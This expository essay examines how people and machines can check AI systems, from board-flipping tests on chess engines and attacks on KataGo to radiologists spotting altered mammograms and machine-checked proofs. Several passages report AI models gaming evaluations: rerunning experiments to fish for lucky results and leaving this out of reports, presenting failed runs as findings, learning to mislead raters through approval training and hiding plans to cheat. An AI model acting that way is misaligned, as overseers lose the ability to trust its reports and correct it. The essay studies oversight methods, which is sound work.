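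Serious contradictions are rare in chess engines. The engine Leela scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and turning the board changed the score by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of 200,000 random positions. Searching eight times as much reduced the number of contradictions by only a factor of three to seven. A search program that bred contradictory positions found up to nine times as many of the worst ones as random sampling did. Stockfish, another engine, also gave contradictory scores, both with a neural network and with an older evaluation formula designed by human experts, so this kind of mistake isn't peculiar to neural networks.

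Such checks probably would not have caught the ring in time. KataGo would presumably misjudge the ring in every orientation, so rotating the board would not reveal the mistake. Another check compares an engine's estimate before and after it plays its own recommended move. This works well on the chess position where Leela recommended a rook move and then cut Black's chance of winning from 68% to zero. In many ring games, however, KataGo's estimate stays near 100% until it is too late, so its estimates are consistent but wrong. The check would help more in the games where the estimate swings back and forth before the end.

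A developer could also train a model to pass the checks without making it more reliable. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together, strong contradictions between a question and its opposite fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but contradictions between differently worded versions of one question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The increase may be due to chance, but there was no sign that the model had become more consistent in general.

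### Asking a differently trained model

Overseers could instead call in a person when two models disagree, but this catches only mistakes that the models don't share. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo also misjudge rings, so their agreement with KataGo would have been falsely reassuring. A KataGo network retrained on ring positions would have disagreed with the original, but nobody could have trained it before someone discovered the attack.

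Some experiments suggest that a model is especially bad at detecting its own faults. *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes one in which researchers gave small language models odd habits, one involving Italian food and another involving submarines. They then used other models as readers, to put the first models' internal activity into words so that an investigator could look for the habit. Detection accuracy for the Italian-food habit was about 0.19 when the reader shared the habit, compared with 0.57 when the reader had the submarine habit and 0.65 when it had neither. For the submarine habit, accuracy was about 0.03 with the reader that shared it and about 0.7 with the other two.

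The same thing can happen when a model checks its own work. In one coding test in *Self-attribution bias*, a model ranked correct code above incorrect code 99% of the time when both came from a fixed collection. When it had just written the code itself, the figure fell to 89%. A test that uses only code from elsewhere would therefore make the checker look more reliable than it is in practice. For most pairs of models, the bias was smaller when one judged the other's output.

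It isn't clear how different the second model has to be. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, raises the worry that a checker built on the same base model as the system it checks may have the same blind spots. In his experiment, models with different trained characters scored stories, and judges favoured stories from their own family only slightly. But this preference may reveal little about shared errors, since two models can make the same mistake without either favouring the other.

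### Radiologists and altered mammograms

The most direct test of experts as a check on an attacked system comes from breast cancer screening. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) trained one network to classify mammograms and a pair of networks to alter them, either by adding signs of cancer to healthy images or by removing those signs from images that showed cancer. The alterations reversed the classifier's answer on 251 of the 363 images (69.1%) it had originally classified correctly. Removing signs of cancer reversed the answer on 42 of 44 images, and adding them reversed it on 209 of 319.

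Five breast radiologists then looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and marked each as real, not real or unsure. They next studied 100 examples, each showing an original, its altered version and the difference between them, with no further explanation, before judging 440 new images.

| Radiologist's experience | Fakes spotted before studying examples | Fakes spotted afterwards | Real images recognised before | Real images recognised afterwards |
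|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

On average, the radiologists spotted 46% of the fakes before studying the examples and 49% afterwards, while their recognition of real images fell from 83% to 78%. Individual results varied widely. The radiologist with 12 years' experience got much better at spotting fakes and barely worse at recognising real images. The one with 13 years' experience spotted more fakes largely by calling more images fake, including real ones. After studying the examples, the least experienced called a larger share of the real images fake than of the fakes. Only the one with seven years' experience was good at recognising both fakes and real images from the start, so a hospital that wanted a human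 check would need to test each checker individually.

Catching a classifier's mistake on a tampered image is harder than stopping a ring attack. Once an attacker has erased a tumour from an image, a radiologist may have nothing left to diagnose, and the classifier's answer may fit the picture even though it is wrong about the patient. Zhou and colleagues therefore asked the radiologists to detect tampering rather than make a diagnosis. The radiologists didn't have patients' earlier scans or notes, which might have revealed some of the fakes.

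The classifier wasn't superhuman either. It identified only 59.5% of the unaltered images with cancer. The study shows that experts can miss alterations that also fool a machine, but it can't show how well they would supervise a machine that outperforms them.

Few studies have directly tested whether a person can catch a superhuman system's blind spots. In *Position* (2025), Fan, Zhang and Yuan searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples and found only nine that dealt seriously with the people who use the attacked systems. They searched by keyword and by automatic comparison of abstracts, so they probably missed some, but even if they missed nine out of ten, the total would be only about 90 papers, or 1% of the list.

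### Faults that people find by hand

People have had more success finding ordinary faults in the work of current AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results as it would an employee's. The October 2026 round used six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements.

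One fault they describe is easy to understand but could have had serious consequences. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty runs as a key finding about what the models could do. A reviewer can notice this without being better at research than GPT-6 Astra, but has to check why the answers are missing.

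Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task in the November round, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Human graders gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. When the models did the judging, they rated their own output above better human work, so replacing the human graders with the same models would have hidden some of the faults.

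Reviewers can also read a model's working, which a Go player never sees. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye describe asking two models to invent a better way of training language models. Both reran nearly identical experiments so that random variation would make a weak method look good. If a useless method's results have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better than it should. One model's report mentioned the reruns only in passing and the other's left them out, but the researchers could read the models' working, where one of them, Fable 5, had described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

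However, these results don't show that people can supervise a superhuman system. The models were worse than Epoch's staff at the tasks, and the staff set the standard. A similar problem affects *TASTE* (2026), in which Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. A model with better judgement than the researchers would also have disagreed with them.

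People aren't always better critics than AI systems, either. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that former journal editors usually preferred an AI's review of an unpublished paper to one by a well-paid expert, without knowing which was which. The AI's reviews may have been better, but the editors' preference alone can't establish that, because a review can be convincing and still be wrong.

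### When the checker is the weak point

Developers often train language models on human approval. People rate the model's answers, a second network learns to imitate their ratings, and developers then train the model to produce answers that this network rates highly. This resembles the attack on KataGo, except that the model trains against an imitation of the human raters instead of a frozen Go program.

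Suppose raters approve 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. A model that is right half the time gets approval for 65% of its answers. It can raise this to 75% either by being right 70% of the time, or by staying at 50% accuracy and making its wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve 60% of them. Both earn the same reward, so training may favour whichever is easier to learn.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested whether the second outcome happens. Human evaluators had a few minutes to judge whether a model's answer to a reading question, or a program it had written, was correct, and the researchers checked their judgments against the true answers. After training on approval, the models convinced the evaluators more often without being right more often. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage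 points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Some models had learned to pick or invent evidence for a wrong answer, and others to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

Researchers later reported bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic, and they didn't find the effect after correcting one of the experiments. So these figures shouldn't be taken as typical of ordinary training. The general danger has better support. In later experiments, models trained on users' approval learned to manipulate the users who rewarded manipulation, and models punished for openly planning to cheat learned to hide their plans.

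The danger is greatest when a reviewer's verdicts go back into training, because training then favors whatever flaws the reviewer misses. Developers can reduce it by keeping some reviewers and tests out of training. They would also have to avoid using those tests to choose between many versions of a model, because doing so would slowly have the same effect.

An outside attacker can also exploit a reviewer's trust. Fan and colleagues argue that people relax their checks after a system has been right several times, so an attacker may do more damage by waiting. In their simulations, attacking more often wasn't always more effective, and well-timed attacks needed fewer alterations. But the simulated people followed rules that the researchers had written, so the results apply to real people only if they behave the same way. The greedy partner in the investment game, who repaid generously before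 keeping the money, is better evidence that the tactic can work on real people.

### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, people can use a much stronger system without having to judge its work. The system writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a fairly small program checks that every step follows from the rules. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that in November 2026 an Anthropic model took 30 hours to produce a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody has to follow the argument to know that it is correct, so it doesn't matter how persuasive the model is or whether it has blind spots that its readers share.

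People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that

$$a^n+b^n=c^n$$

has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. Suppose someone carelessly adds the condition that $n$ is less than 3. No whole number lies between 2 and 3, so the new statement is true for a trivial reason, and the checker will accept a one-line proof of it. Statements are usually much shorter than their proofs, so this is a far smaller job than checking the argument, but a long statement full of technical definitions can hide the same kind of mistake.

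The method works only for claims that someone can state exactly and a machine can prove. The claim that KataGo never loses a winning position to an amateur is exact enough once "amateur" is defined, but Go has far too many positions to check them all, and nobody knows a shorter proof. In chess endgames with at most seven pieces, a tablebase gives the correct result, so no one has to trust an engine's judgement. There is no formal statement to prove for a mammogram. Zhou and colleagues knew which of their original images showed cancer from the patients' biopsies.
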